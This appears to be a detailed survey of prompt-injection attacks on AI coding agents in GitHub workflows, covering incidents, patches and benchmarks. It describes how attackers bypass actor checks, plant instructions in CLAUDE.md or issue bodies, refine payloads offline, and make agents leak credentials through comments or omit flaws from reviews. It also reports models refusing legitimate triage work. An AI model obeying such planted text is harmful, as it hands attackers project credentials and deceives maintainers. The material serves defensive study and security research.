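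The checkout change also helps protect agents that load an outsider's configuration file as operator-level instructions, because the file normally reaches the runner with the rest of the fork's code. But the change does not apply when a workflow fetches the code with another command or starts from an issue comment. An agent can also still read the pull request's title and description and request the diff.

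The largest change is to `pull_request_target` itself. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) says that GitHub will block the event in public repositories unless an applicable policy explicitly allows it. GitHub had first planned to enforce the rule on 2 November. Before enforcement, an evaluation mode records which workflow runs the rule would block but lets them continue. The default does not replace a project's existing policy, and private repositories are exempt.

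A project that relies on the event for automated review can opt back in, which leaves its agent as exposed as before. The block will therefore mostly protect projects that no longer need the event or never understood its risks. It does not affect agents triggered by issues.

GitHub has also begun holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* notes that GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies these runs or how many harmless ones it holds. A system built to detect malicious automation might not flag a bug report containing instructions in plain English, but nobody outside GitHub can know without seeing the criteria.

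According to RunsOn, since June 2026 `pull_request` workflows have waited for approval when another workflow opened the pull request with its repository token. An attacker who tricks an agent into opening a pull request with that token therefore cannot trigger further `pull_request` workflows without someone's approval.

The other rule concerns environments, which are named groups of secrets with their own access conditions. Under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks an environment's branch rules against the project's default branch for `pull_request_target` runs. Maintainers therefore can't rely on restricting an environment to the default branch to keep these runs out.

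### Who may start the agent

GitHub's rules decide whether a workflow starts, but some AI components also check who triggered it before they call the model. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action accepts only people with write access to the repository. The standard Claude workflow starts when anyone mentions @claude in a comment. The action then looks up the commenter's permissions and stops before calling the model if the commenter lacks write access.

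Wiz compared the popular AI actions and found that only Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action had such a check built in. Google's Gemini action, GitHub's own AI inference action, Anthropic's separate security review action, Qodo's PR-Agent and CodeRabbit's AI reviewer all left it to the workflow's author. Wiz calls this a design choice and not a bug, but points out that the author may not understand what the choice involves.

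Wiz recommends that actions without a check use a condition that admits only the repository's owner, members of its organisation and invited collaborators. Such an author filter stopped every pull request attack in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, but it also denied outsiders the automated service. Some workflows have no filter. Isbarov and colleagues tested an example workflow for the coding agent Cline in which anyone could start the agent by mentioning @cline in a comment.

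Most people who report bugs have no write access, so a triage agent that required it would ignore most of the reports it is meant to sort. Claude Code Action therefore has a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that lists users who may start the agent without write access. An asterisk allows everyone. Anthropic's example triage workflow used the asterisk, with a comment that triage required it if users without write access created issues.

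Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised projects to use it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as permission to label issues. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, argued that even this use was unsafe. He pointed out that permission to write to issues also allows editing or deleting other people's issues, and that the run needs an Anthropic key, which is itself worth stealing. By default, the action also published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, so a stranger could try to make the agent include a secret there.

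RyotaK reported these problems on 17 January 2026. By then, many projects had copied the example workflow, and on 17 February someone exploited a similar configuration at Cline. Anthropic turned the public summary off by default and blocked other ways for data to leave the run. RyotaK still advises against the setting, because he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and does not consider it strong enough for untrusted input.

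### Names that pass the check

How well an actor check works depends on how it identifies the actor. Software can also act on GitHub through a GitHub App, an identity that a developer registers for an automated service and whose username ends in "[bot]". The permission check in Claude Code Action approved any actor whose username ended that way, without looking up what the App was allowed to do in the repository.

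Anyone can register an App and install it in their own repository. RyotaK showed that the App can then open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An attacker could thus submit text under a bot's name and pass a check that would have stopped the attacker's own account. The check let bots through on the reasoning that administrators install Apps they trust.

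Claude Code Action had a second check that confirmed the actor was a human user. It ran in tag mode, where the agent answers a mention of @claude, but not in agent mode, where the workflow supplies a fixed task. Triage workflows used agent mode, so the flaw affected them.

RyotaK demonstrated an attack on a workflow modelled on the one that triaged issues for Claude Code. He wrote an issue that looked like an error message, and Claude ran the commands in it to try to recover from the apparent error. Those commands exposed credentials from the run, which Claude then wrote into the issue. An attacker could have used them to obtain another token with permission to change the project's code and workflows. Anthropic's repository for the action itself had a similar workflow, so an attacker might have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

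Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10, or "high", under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding the check for a human user to agent mode. Work on the related problems continued into April, and version 1.0.94 of the action contains all the fixes. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

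The attack also required a public repository with an agent-mode workflow that started on an event the App could cause. The model had to follow the planted text, and the workflow had to give the agent a credential worth taking and a way to publish it. The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used this exact method against a live target, and says that RyotaK demonstrated it only in his own test repositories.

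Wiz examined the same permission check and described a weaker version of the attack, which worked only if the project had first relaxed its settings for bots. Codex Action had the same fault when a project allowed all bots. Wiz's account is consistent with RyotaK's, because Wiz describes a two-stage check and RyotaK found a mode in which the second stage was missing.

Wiz also found that an attacker could sometimes get through even when a project trusted only a single named bot. The check compared names, so if nobody had registered the trusted bot's name, an attacker could register an App under it. Projects that trust an unregistered name are probably uncommon.

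A more common setting allowed Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's dependencies, to start the agent. An outsider can post a comment that tells Dependabot to act on a pull request, and GitHub may then record Dependabot as the actor of the event the outsider prompted. In Wiz's test, Claude Code Action rejected a run under the researcher's own name but accepted the next one, which appeared to come from Dependabot.

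OpenAI responded to Wiz by adding a setting for individual bots and removing Dependabot from the actors it trusted automatically. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that an allowed bot does not need write access. The change warns careful readers, but projects that keep allowing Dependabot still have the problem.

### Text that changes after the check

An actor check happens at the start of a run, but the agent may fetch the issue later. If someone changes the issue in between, the agent reads text that was not there when the trusted user triggered the event. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which step happens first.

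RyotaK combined this gap with the open triage setting. The attacker opens an issue that gets the triage agent to reveal its repository token, which can edit issues. The attacker then waits for a trusted user to open an issue that mentions @claude, and uses the token to insert instructions into that issue before the agent fetches it. This second run passes the actor check because the trusted user triggered it. It also has access to credentials that can be used to get a token with write access to the code.

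Timing makes this chain harder to carry out than the description suggests. A repository token expires when its job ends, and the triage workflow for Claude Code limited the agent's step to five minutes. The trusted user would have had to post the mention while the stolen token still worked, which could happen in a busy repository.

Anthropic fixed the gap by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered it. This should also stop a simpler trick, in which a stranger files a harmless issue, waits for a maintainer to call the agent, and rewrites the issue before the agent reads it.

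The repair cannot help when the instructions were already in the thread before the maintainer mentioned the agent. A maintainer may mention @claude under a stranger's bug report because the report looks genuine, unaware that it contains hidden text. The actor check then correctly finds that the maintainer has write access, but it does not check who wrote the rest of the thread, which the agent needs to read to do what the maintainer asked.

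### Runs that a developer starts

In some attacks, a developer starts the agent during ordinary work, so no workflow is needed. In February 2026, Orca Security described an attack of this kind on GitHub Codespaces, which provides ready-made development environments in the cloud. When a developer opened one of these environments from a GitHub issue, GitHub automatically gave the issue's description to Copilot, its AI assistant, as a prompt.

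The developer did not have to type a request. Orca first tested this by writing an issue that asked for a dark colour scheme and adding an instruction for Copilot to talk like a pirate. Copilot followed the instruction. An attacker could hide a more harmful one in an HTML comment.

Orca then used the technique to steal the codespace's repository token, which usually allows both reading and writing. Orca prepared a pull request containing a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file, in this case the one where the codespace stored its token. The hidden instruction told Copilot to download the pull request and read the link. A safeguard was meant to keep Copilot inside the project's folder, but it did not check where links led.

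Copilot created a file that referred to a web address on the attacker's server, with the token included in the address. The code editor automatically contacted such addresses to look up how a file should be formatted, which sent the token to the attacker. The attacker needed only to open an issue and a pull request, but a developer with access to the project then had to open a codespace from that issue. The Hacker News reports that Orca named the attack RoguePilot and that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, has since patched the flaw.

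An earlier demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), considered a developer with one public repository and several private ones, whose AI assistant could reach all of them through GitHub's official connector. The attacker opened a malicious issue in the public repository. The attack began when the developer asked the assistant to look at the repository's open issues, so the developer did not have to choose the malicious one.

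The researchers used Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop application. The assistant read the issues until it came to the malicious one, which asked for information about the project's author. It then collected material from the private repositories and put it in a new pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the invented user's salary and plan to move to South America.

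Invariant Labs, which sells defenses against such attacks, says GitHub cannot solve the problem by repairing its connector. The connector only did what the developer's account was permitted to do, and every tool involved was genuine. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an assistant to one repository per session, which would have prevented the transfer from the private repositories to the public one.

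Claude's desktop application asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so a careful developer could have noticed that a request about public issues had led the assistant to open private files, and stopped the attack. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to always allow such calls and stop watching what the assistant does.

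## When the model obeys the planted text

Once the outsider's text is in the agent's context, the attack succeeds only if the model follows the text instead of just examining it. Whether it does depends on the model, how well the attacker writes, and where the harness places the text, which the attacker can sometimes influence.

### Two levels of trust

A harness builds the model's input from parts that carry different levels of authority. The operator's instructions rank highest, including the system prompt that describes the agent's job, the task set in the workflow file and any standing guidance from the project. The material for the task, such as a bug report or a diff, ranks below them. Developers train their models to follow the operator and to treat the material as something to examine. If a bug report contains an instruction to print a password, a well-trained model should note the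 odd sentence and carry on labelling the report.

In practice, outsiders' text is often poorly separated from the agent's instructions. When a workflow pastes an issue or pull request into the message that sets the task, only the surrounding words show that an outsider wrote it. Isbarov and colleagues say that such text gets "user-turn" trust, which is below the operator's but is the level at which a model normally takes requests.

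The harness presents operator-level text to the model as the owner's, so an attacker whose text is placed there doesn't have to convince the model to follow it.

### How a fork's file becomes an instruction

Most coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the repository. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. Developers use the file to explain how to run the project's tests or which coding style to follow. The file is useful only if the agent obeys it, so the harnesses give it authority. Gemini CLI loads it as trusted project memory, and Anthropic's GitHub action prompts the model to "always read and follow" it.

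An outsider can exploit this without getting anything merged:

1. The outsider adds or changes the configuration file in a fork and opens a pull request.
2. The review workflow checks out the merge commit, which contains the fork's version of the file.
3. The harness starts, finds a file with the expected name and loads it as guidance from the project.
4. The model reviews the pull request under instructions that the pull request's own author wrote.

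The harness identifies the file by its name and location and does not check who wrote it. When the model reads the text, nothing marks it as coming from outside, so training a model to distrust pull request descriptions does not prevent this attack. The attack works only if the workflow puts the fork's files on the runner. GitHub's checkout change of June 2026 now prevents that by default under `pull_request_target`.

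### The same payload at both levels

GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, is the most direct test of how much the level matters. For each run, their software created a public repository, installed a real workflow, submitted an issue or pull request containing the attack, waited for the job to finish and then deleted the repository. A program checked GitHub for concrete evidence such as a leaked token. When the attack was meant to distort a review, a Gemini model judged the result and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

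The researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, running each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. Of the 23 attack-workflow pairings, 15 succeeded with at least one model. The table below counts an attack as successful if it worked in all five runs. On GitHub, each attack worked in either all of its runs or none.

| Model | Successful attacks through an issue or pull request body | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
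|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The GPT models faced fewer body attacks because the Codex workflow handles only pull requests. The table leaves out an attack that runs up the project's bill. Placed in the pull request body, it worked against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because it only asks the agent to do more of its ordinary work, so the model has little reason to refuse.

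Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the table that was placed in the pull request body, but only two resisted the attacks placed in the configuration file. To separate the effect of the location from that of the message, Isbarov and colleagues compared the two locations with the model and workflow held fixed. They compared two payloads on each of the seven models that had not resisted the configuration file attacks, which gives fourteen comparisons. In ten of them, the payload worked only from the configuration file. In the other four, it worked from both places. These were both payloads on GPT-4o mini and the one requesting a favourable review on the two Gemini Flash models.

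One of the comparisons used an instruction to recover the key to the project's account with Google. On each of the three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request body but succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

Isbarov and colleagues call the paired payloads identical in one passage and "semantically identical" in another, so the wording may have differed. Their paraphrase test suggests the exact wording matters little. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite two payloads ten times for each route, changing the phrasing, the order of sections and the harmless text around the instruction. They ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty versions in the configuration file worked, and all twenty in the pull request body failed.

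*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) also suggests that presentation has a limited effect once text has the operator's authority. In its test of the OpenCode agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average attack success rate was about 83 per cent with the malicious text at the start of the rule file, 74 per cent in the middle and 77 per cent at the end. The test covered only five software packages, and the attack optimised its wording automatically, so the rates don't carry over to a hand-written file.

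The two models that resisted the configuration file show that a model can refuse even text that appears to come from the owner. Since they couldn't see where the file came from, they presumably reacted to its content. An instruction to reveal a credential looks suspicious from anyone, but a less obvious one that could plausibly appear in a real project's file would be harder to recognise. Defenders also can't just wait for better models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both files.

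### A reviewer told not to look

One of the configuration-file attacks steals nothing and needs no shell. The pull request adds a security module to Flask, a Python framework for building websites. The module is supposed to stop other sites from submitting forms in a user's name by comparing a secret token from the form with the expected value.

The module compares tokens with Python's ordinary equality operator. This can take slightly longer when more of the token is right, so an attacker who times many requests may be able to work out the token. The standard fix is a comparison function that takes the same time whatever the input. The malicious code includes a false comment that the comparison already works this way.

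The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer not to flag comparison operators in security code, on the grounds that a separate team reviews those modules. In the test, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. Claude flagged the flaw in a baseline run without the file, so it could find the problem, and the file caused it to leave the flaw out of its review.

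This failure is hard to notice because the agent runs no strange command and posts a normal review. The instruction isn't absurd either, since a real project might well divide its reviews between teams.

### Other platforms and small samples

Isbarov and colleagues repeated the false review attack and a token theft on GitLab and Hugging Face, using Claude Code in workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when the planted text was in CLAUDE.md. When it was in the pull request body, both failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the token theft still worked in all five runs, and the false review worked in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the two levels, but they did not examine its internals. The result shows that a model's resistance to body text can disappear when the same model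 runs in a different harness.

Five runs are too few to establish that an attack never works. With no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For five runs this is 3.84/8.84, or about 43 per cent. An attack that fails in all five runs could therefore still have a success rate as high as 43 per cent, and one that succeeds in all five could have a rate as low as 57 per cent. The difference between the two routes is better supported than any single result of no successes, because it recurs across models and paraphrases.

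### Real attacks replayed on newer models

GitInject tested researcher-designed attacks on real workflows, whereas Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 real attacks from their census against simulated agents. They gave each of five models the title and raw text of the issue or pull request, along with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The model could output requests to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The researchers recorded these requests but did not carry them out.

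Each model responded once to the raw text and once to a control version without HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs. A triage agent adds labels as part of its normal work, so Nakibly and Babo counted an action as obedience only if the model took it with the hidden text present and not without it. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the five models tested, first reviewed the responses, and the researchers then checked by hand every response it had marked as obedient.

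GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed eight of the 43 attacks, one of them only in part. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none. In one case, Luna tried to contact the attacker's server and print the runner's environment variables. In four others, it applied the labels the attacker wanted. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, possibly because choosing labels is a triage agent's normal work.

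Seven of Luna's eight failures involved triage agents. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to pick a small, cheap model, so the weakest model in the test is also a likely choice for triage, the job that strangers can reach most easily.

Resisting the planted text sometimes meant leaving the legitimate task undone. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 raw runs, and Sonnet in 16. After the researchers removed the hidden text, Opus still refused in six runs and Sonnet in four, so something in the visible report apparently triggered those refusals. If the attacker wrote the issue, the project loses little when the agent ignores it. It would matter more if a stranger's comment could make a review agent refuse to examine somebody else's pull request, but the researchers did not test this. Sonnet pointed out the injection in 24 raw runs and Haiku in 12, often while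 completing the task, which is a better outcome for the project.

No model obeyed an attack after the filter removed HTML comments. This result was almost certain from the design, since the census includes only hidden text and all 43 attacks were in HTML comments. It shows that the filter works against what attackers have hidden so far, but the filter also deletes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents.

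The four clean results are encouraging but limited. By the formula above, 0 of 43 is compatible with a success rate of about 8 per cent, and the true uncertainty is larger because eleven of the 43 were copies of one bait issue. Each model responded only once to each attack, with a system prompt that approximated the real project's. Above all, these were attacks that people happened to post, and most show little sign of having been systematically refined against a particular model.

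### What determined attackers achieve

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to see what people could do with an incentive and immediate feedback. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies took part in the research.

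Each scenario began partway through an agent's task, with one place where the participant could insert text. In the 15 coding scenarios, that place might be a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The model then had one turn to carry out a particular harmful action, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. In most scenarios, its final reply also had to conceal what had happened.

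Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest rate of the three types, at 2.51 per cent, against 4.82 per cent for agents using other kinds of tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this may be because the coding transcripts, which came from real agents, resemble the material developers use in safety training.

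These rates understate how often the models obeyed, because an attack usually counted as successful only if the model's reply hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and the more robust models did so in 1 to 3 per cent. The higher figures are often the relevant ones for an unattended workflow, because an attacker who steals a credential has it whether or not the agent's comment mentions the theft.

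Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But a public workflow file shows much of a coding agent's prompt and tools, so this gap in knowledge is smaller than it would be for a private email assistant. The rates also average over beginners, early drafts and failed ideas, so a skilled attacker with a finished attack could exceed them.

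Participants' attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, but they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

Many of the effective attacks disguised planted text as something with more authority. The most successful strategy imitated the model's own reasoning, and another imitated the markers that a harness uses to separate parts of the input. A third family presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, using a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. These attackers were trying to get the level of trust that the harness automatically gives a configuration file. However, most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the fake reasoning might work less well on an agent that reasons before acting.

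After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American testing body CAISI, also highlights this one-way pattern. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses would therefore do better to develop the text against the strongest one available.

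The competition's models date from 2025, but attacks still succeed in later benchmarks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) put malicious instructions in emails, files and web pages, and reports that the attacks succeeded in 7 of 30 cases on Codex (23.3 per cent) and 5 of 30 on Claude Code (16.7 per cent). The difference is too small to rank the agents. Claude Code also completed noticeably less of its legitimate work under attack, which may partly explain its lower rate.

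### Developers' own figures

Developers report similar tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection in its section on agents. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers in the general injection benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

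The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a web browser. That is a strong result for browsing, but a browser agent gets hostile text from web pages and does not load a stranger's CLAUDE.md as guidance from its owner.

The attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacks used. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 0.5 per cent in the public competition and 2.5 per cent when the researchers reran the attacks that had succeeded on at least one model. It was 4.7 per cent in a separate Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong".

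*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives further reasons for caution in comparing models. It describes a test in which Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions, including coding sessions. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so it may well be less effective against another company's models. Replaying a session on a different model can also produce unexpected behaviour.

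OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, so this claim is little evidence of how Astra would handle a hostile bug report.

### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three main ways to make obedience less likely without changing what the agent can do.

The first is training, in which a developer gives the model many examples of material with planted instructions and rewards it for continuing with the original task. This probably explains much of the difference between model families. In the competition, general ability predicted resistance only weakly, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against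 Kimi. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models with nearly 42,000 attack runs, also found that greater capability does not by itself make a model resistant.

Input marking makes the boundary between instructions and material clearer. The harness puts outside text between delimiters, or alters it in a recognisable way, and includes an instruction never to follow commands in marked text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting. An attacker can forge the delimiter that ends the marked section. When Nakibly and Babo used language models to classify the hidden text in their census, they guarded against this by first removing any imitation delimiters.

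INFUSE found that strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence it tested, although the effect on the agent's normal work varied by model. This defence doesn't help much if the harness loads the attacker's configuration file as part of the trusted instructions, because the agent then receives the malicious text as instructions to trust.

Detectors are separate models or filters that read outside text before the agent does and block anything that looks like an attack. They are often trained on attacks typed into chatbots. INFUSE found that classifiers trained this way transferred poorly to instructions embedded in an agent's working environment, and Shah found much the same with log entries. Attacks in configuration files would be even harder to detect, because legitimate configuration files also consist of instructions to an AI.

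False alarms are also a problem when real attacks are rare. In Nakibly and Babo's census, human review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a strong model had labelled as attacks. At that rate, a project that blocked every flagged issue would mostly turn away honest contributors.

All three measures make attackers who adapt less likely to succeed, but do not reliably stop them. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

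### Free retries

PYMNTS reports that a 1 per cent success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker still represents "meaningful risk". The main reason is that an attacker can try again. As in the earlier calculation for a 95 per cent defence, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of each attempt. At a 1 per cent success rate, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

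Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances. The table shows by how much for three Claude models, comparing the formula's prediction with the measured rate, using figures that The Decoder and Schneier on Security report.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
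| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower in every row, probably because an average success rate combines easy targets with nearly impossible ones. Suppose that an attack has a 10 per cent chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the one vulnerable scenario. The overall rate is then about 10 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent expected if every scenario had a 1 per cent chance. GitInject's results on GitHub fit this explanation, because each attack on a given model either worked every time or failed every time. Posting a failed text again would probably have achieved nothing.

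Attackers also benefit from reusing text that has worked once, because it is much more likely than a new text to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The number of successful attacks in the competition grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no general sign of running out of ideas.

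An attacker can refine a payload without posting every attempt in the target repository, where a hundred malicious issues would probably attract a maintainer's attention. Isbarov and colleagues show that for many workflows, anyone can reconstruct the agent's prompt from the public workflow file, insert a trial payload and send the result directly to the model. Each trial takes less than five seconds, compared with one or two minutes for a run on GitHub. They developed one of their attacks on an OpenAI model this way, then confirmed that it worked on GitHub. An attacker who did the same would pay for the model calls, and the maintainers would see only the final version.

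## What a steered agent can steal, and what it can cost

A model that follows an attacker's instructions is limited to the permissions of its run, but many runs have broad ones. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, Anthropic's GitHub integration by default lets Claude read and change a project's code, workflow files, issues, pull requests and discussions.

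### What the run holds

An attacker with the repository token can act on the project through GitHub, which may include editing other people's issues or changing the code, depending on the token's permissions. The model provider's key lets the attacker run models at the project's expense. Cloud credentials can lead to servers and stored data unrelated to the repository. A publishing token lets the attacker release software under the project's name.

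During the run, the agent also has access to files, including the repository and whatever earlier steps of the job left on the disk. It often has a shell too, which lets it run ordinary programs, including some that inspect the machine. As a result, it can often find credentials that nobody meant to give it.

Some agents can do damage without access to a shell or secrets. Microsoft found an attack on a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests. The attacker filed an issue asking for "diagnostic telemetry", with steps for adding it. The agent followed them and put an invisible image tag into a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the tokens that kept them logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test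 payloads.

### Copies left within reach

Workflows commonly pass a secret, such as the key for calling the model, to a program as an environment variable, which is a named value attached to a running process. When that process starts another one, the new process normally inherits a copy. A harness can remove the key from the environment of the shell it starts for the agent, but the harness's own process keeps a copy because it needs the key to call the model. On Linux, a process can often inspect other processes that run under the same user account, so the agent may be able to recover the key from the harness's process.

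Isbarov and colleagues found that Gemini CLI withheld the Google key from the commands it ran, but that an agent that obeyed the planted GEMINI.md file could still recover the key from the parent process.

A credential can also remain on disk. GitHub's standard checkout component saves the repository token in the downloaded repository's Git settings so that later steps can use it. Isbarov and colleagues found that an agent could read the token there in a lightly encoded form, after the runner's sandbox and network limits had blocked three simpler attempts. A project can stop the token from being saved with one setting, but this does not protect a provider key in another process.

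A simulation can easily miss these details. Isbarov and colleagues checked three simulated benchmarks against 69 attack routes, 14 of which worked on real GitHub runners. The best simulator predicted four of the 14 and the other two predicted none, because they did not reproduce the files and processes on a runner. The benchmarks were not designed to make these predictions, but a developer who relied on one could wrongly conclude that a credential was out of reach.

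### A comment is enough to get it out

An attacker often doesn't need a server to receive data stolen through a coding agent, because the project already lets the agent write where anyone can read. The agent can put a credential in a comment, an edited issue, a review or a commit. The job's log, which maintainers seldom read, may also expose the credential. A firewall that blocks connections to unfamiliar servers may therefore not stop the theft.

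GitHub checks these places for credentials, but it recognises them by their usual form, such as the opening characters shared by all tokens of one type. If the agent encodes the credential or leaves off its beginning, the check misses it, and the attacker can easily restore the original. A firewall doesn't help either, because the run needs to contact GitHub.

### Four permitted commands on Google's repository

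In December 2025, the security company Aikido showed that an agent needs little to carry out such a theft. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes an attack on the workflow that triaged issues for Google's Gemini CLI repository. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables before adding them to the prompt. This is a standard precaution against script injection, but it doesn't stop the model from reading the text and following instructions in it.

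Google had limited the agent to four harmless-looking shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The run also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. Daelman filed an issue about a broken login button and added a passage disguised as extra instructions from the project's GEMINI.md file. The model followed those instructions and used the editing command to put the Gemini key and the repository token into the issue's text.

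Daelman ran the attack in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real Google credentials leaked. Google fixed its workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Other vendors' agents were safer by default. Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action both had actor checks switched on. If a workflow's author let anyone trigger Claude, Aikido could almost always get a privileged repository token out of it, even if Claude had to fetch the malicious text itself. An attack on Codex also required a second unsafe setting, because Codex drops administrator rights on the runner by default. GitHub's AI Inference action was exposed only if the author had switched on a connector that lets the model act on GitHub.

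Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman concedes that only some of the workflows had a confirmed attack route and that some of those required collaborator permissions, so the figure doesn't show how many of these companies an outsider could have stolen from.

### The same pattern in three vendors' agents

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) reports attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan worked on the Google and GitHub attacks with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

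The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities and is separate from Claude Code Action. It copied the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools and passed on every environment variable. Guan wrote a title that made Claude run commands and report the credentials it found as if they were a security finding. The action then posted them in a comment.

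Anthropic left the tools unlimited by default, but an outsider could steal secrets only if a project's maintainers had chosen to make those secrets available to pull requests from forks, for instance through `pull_request_target`.

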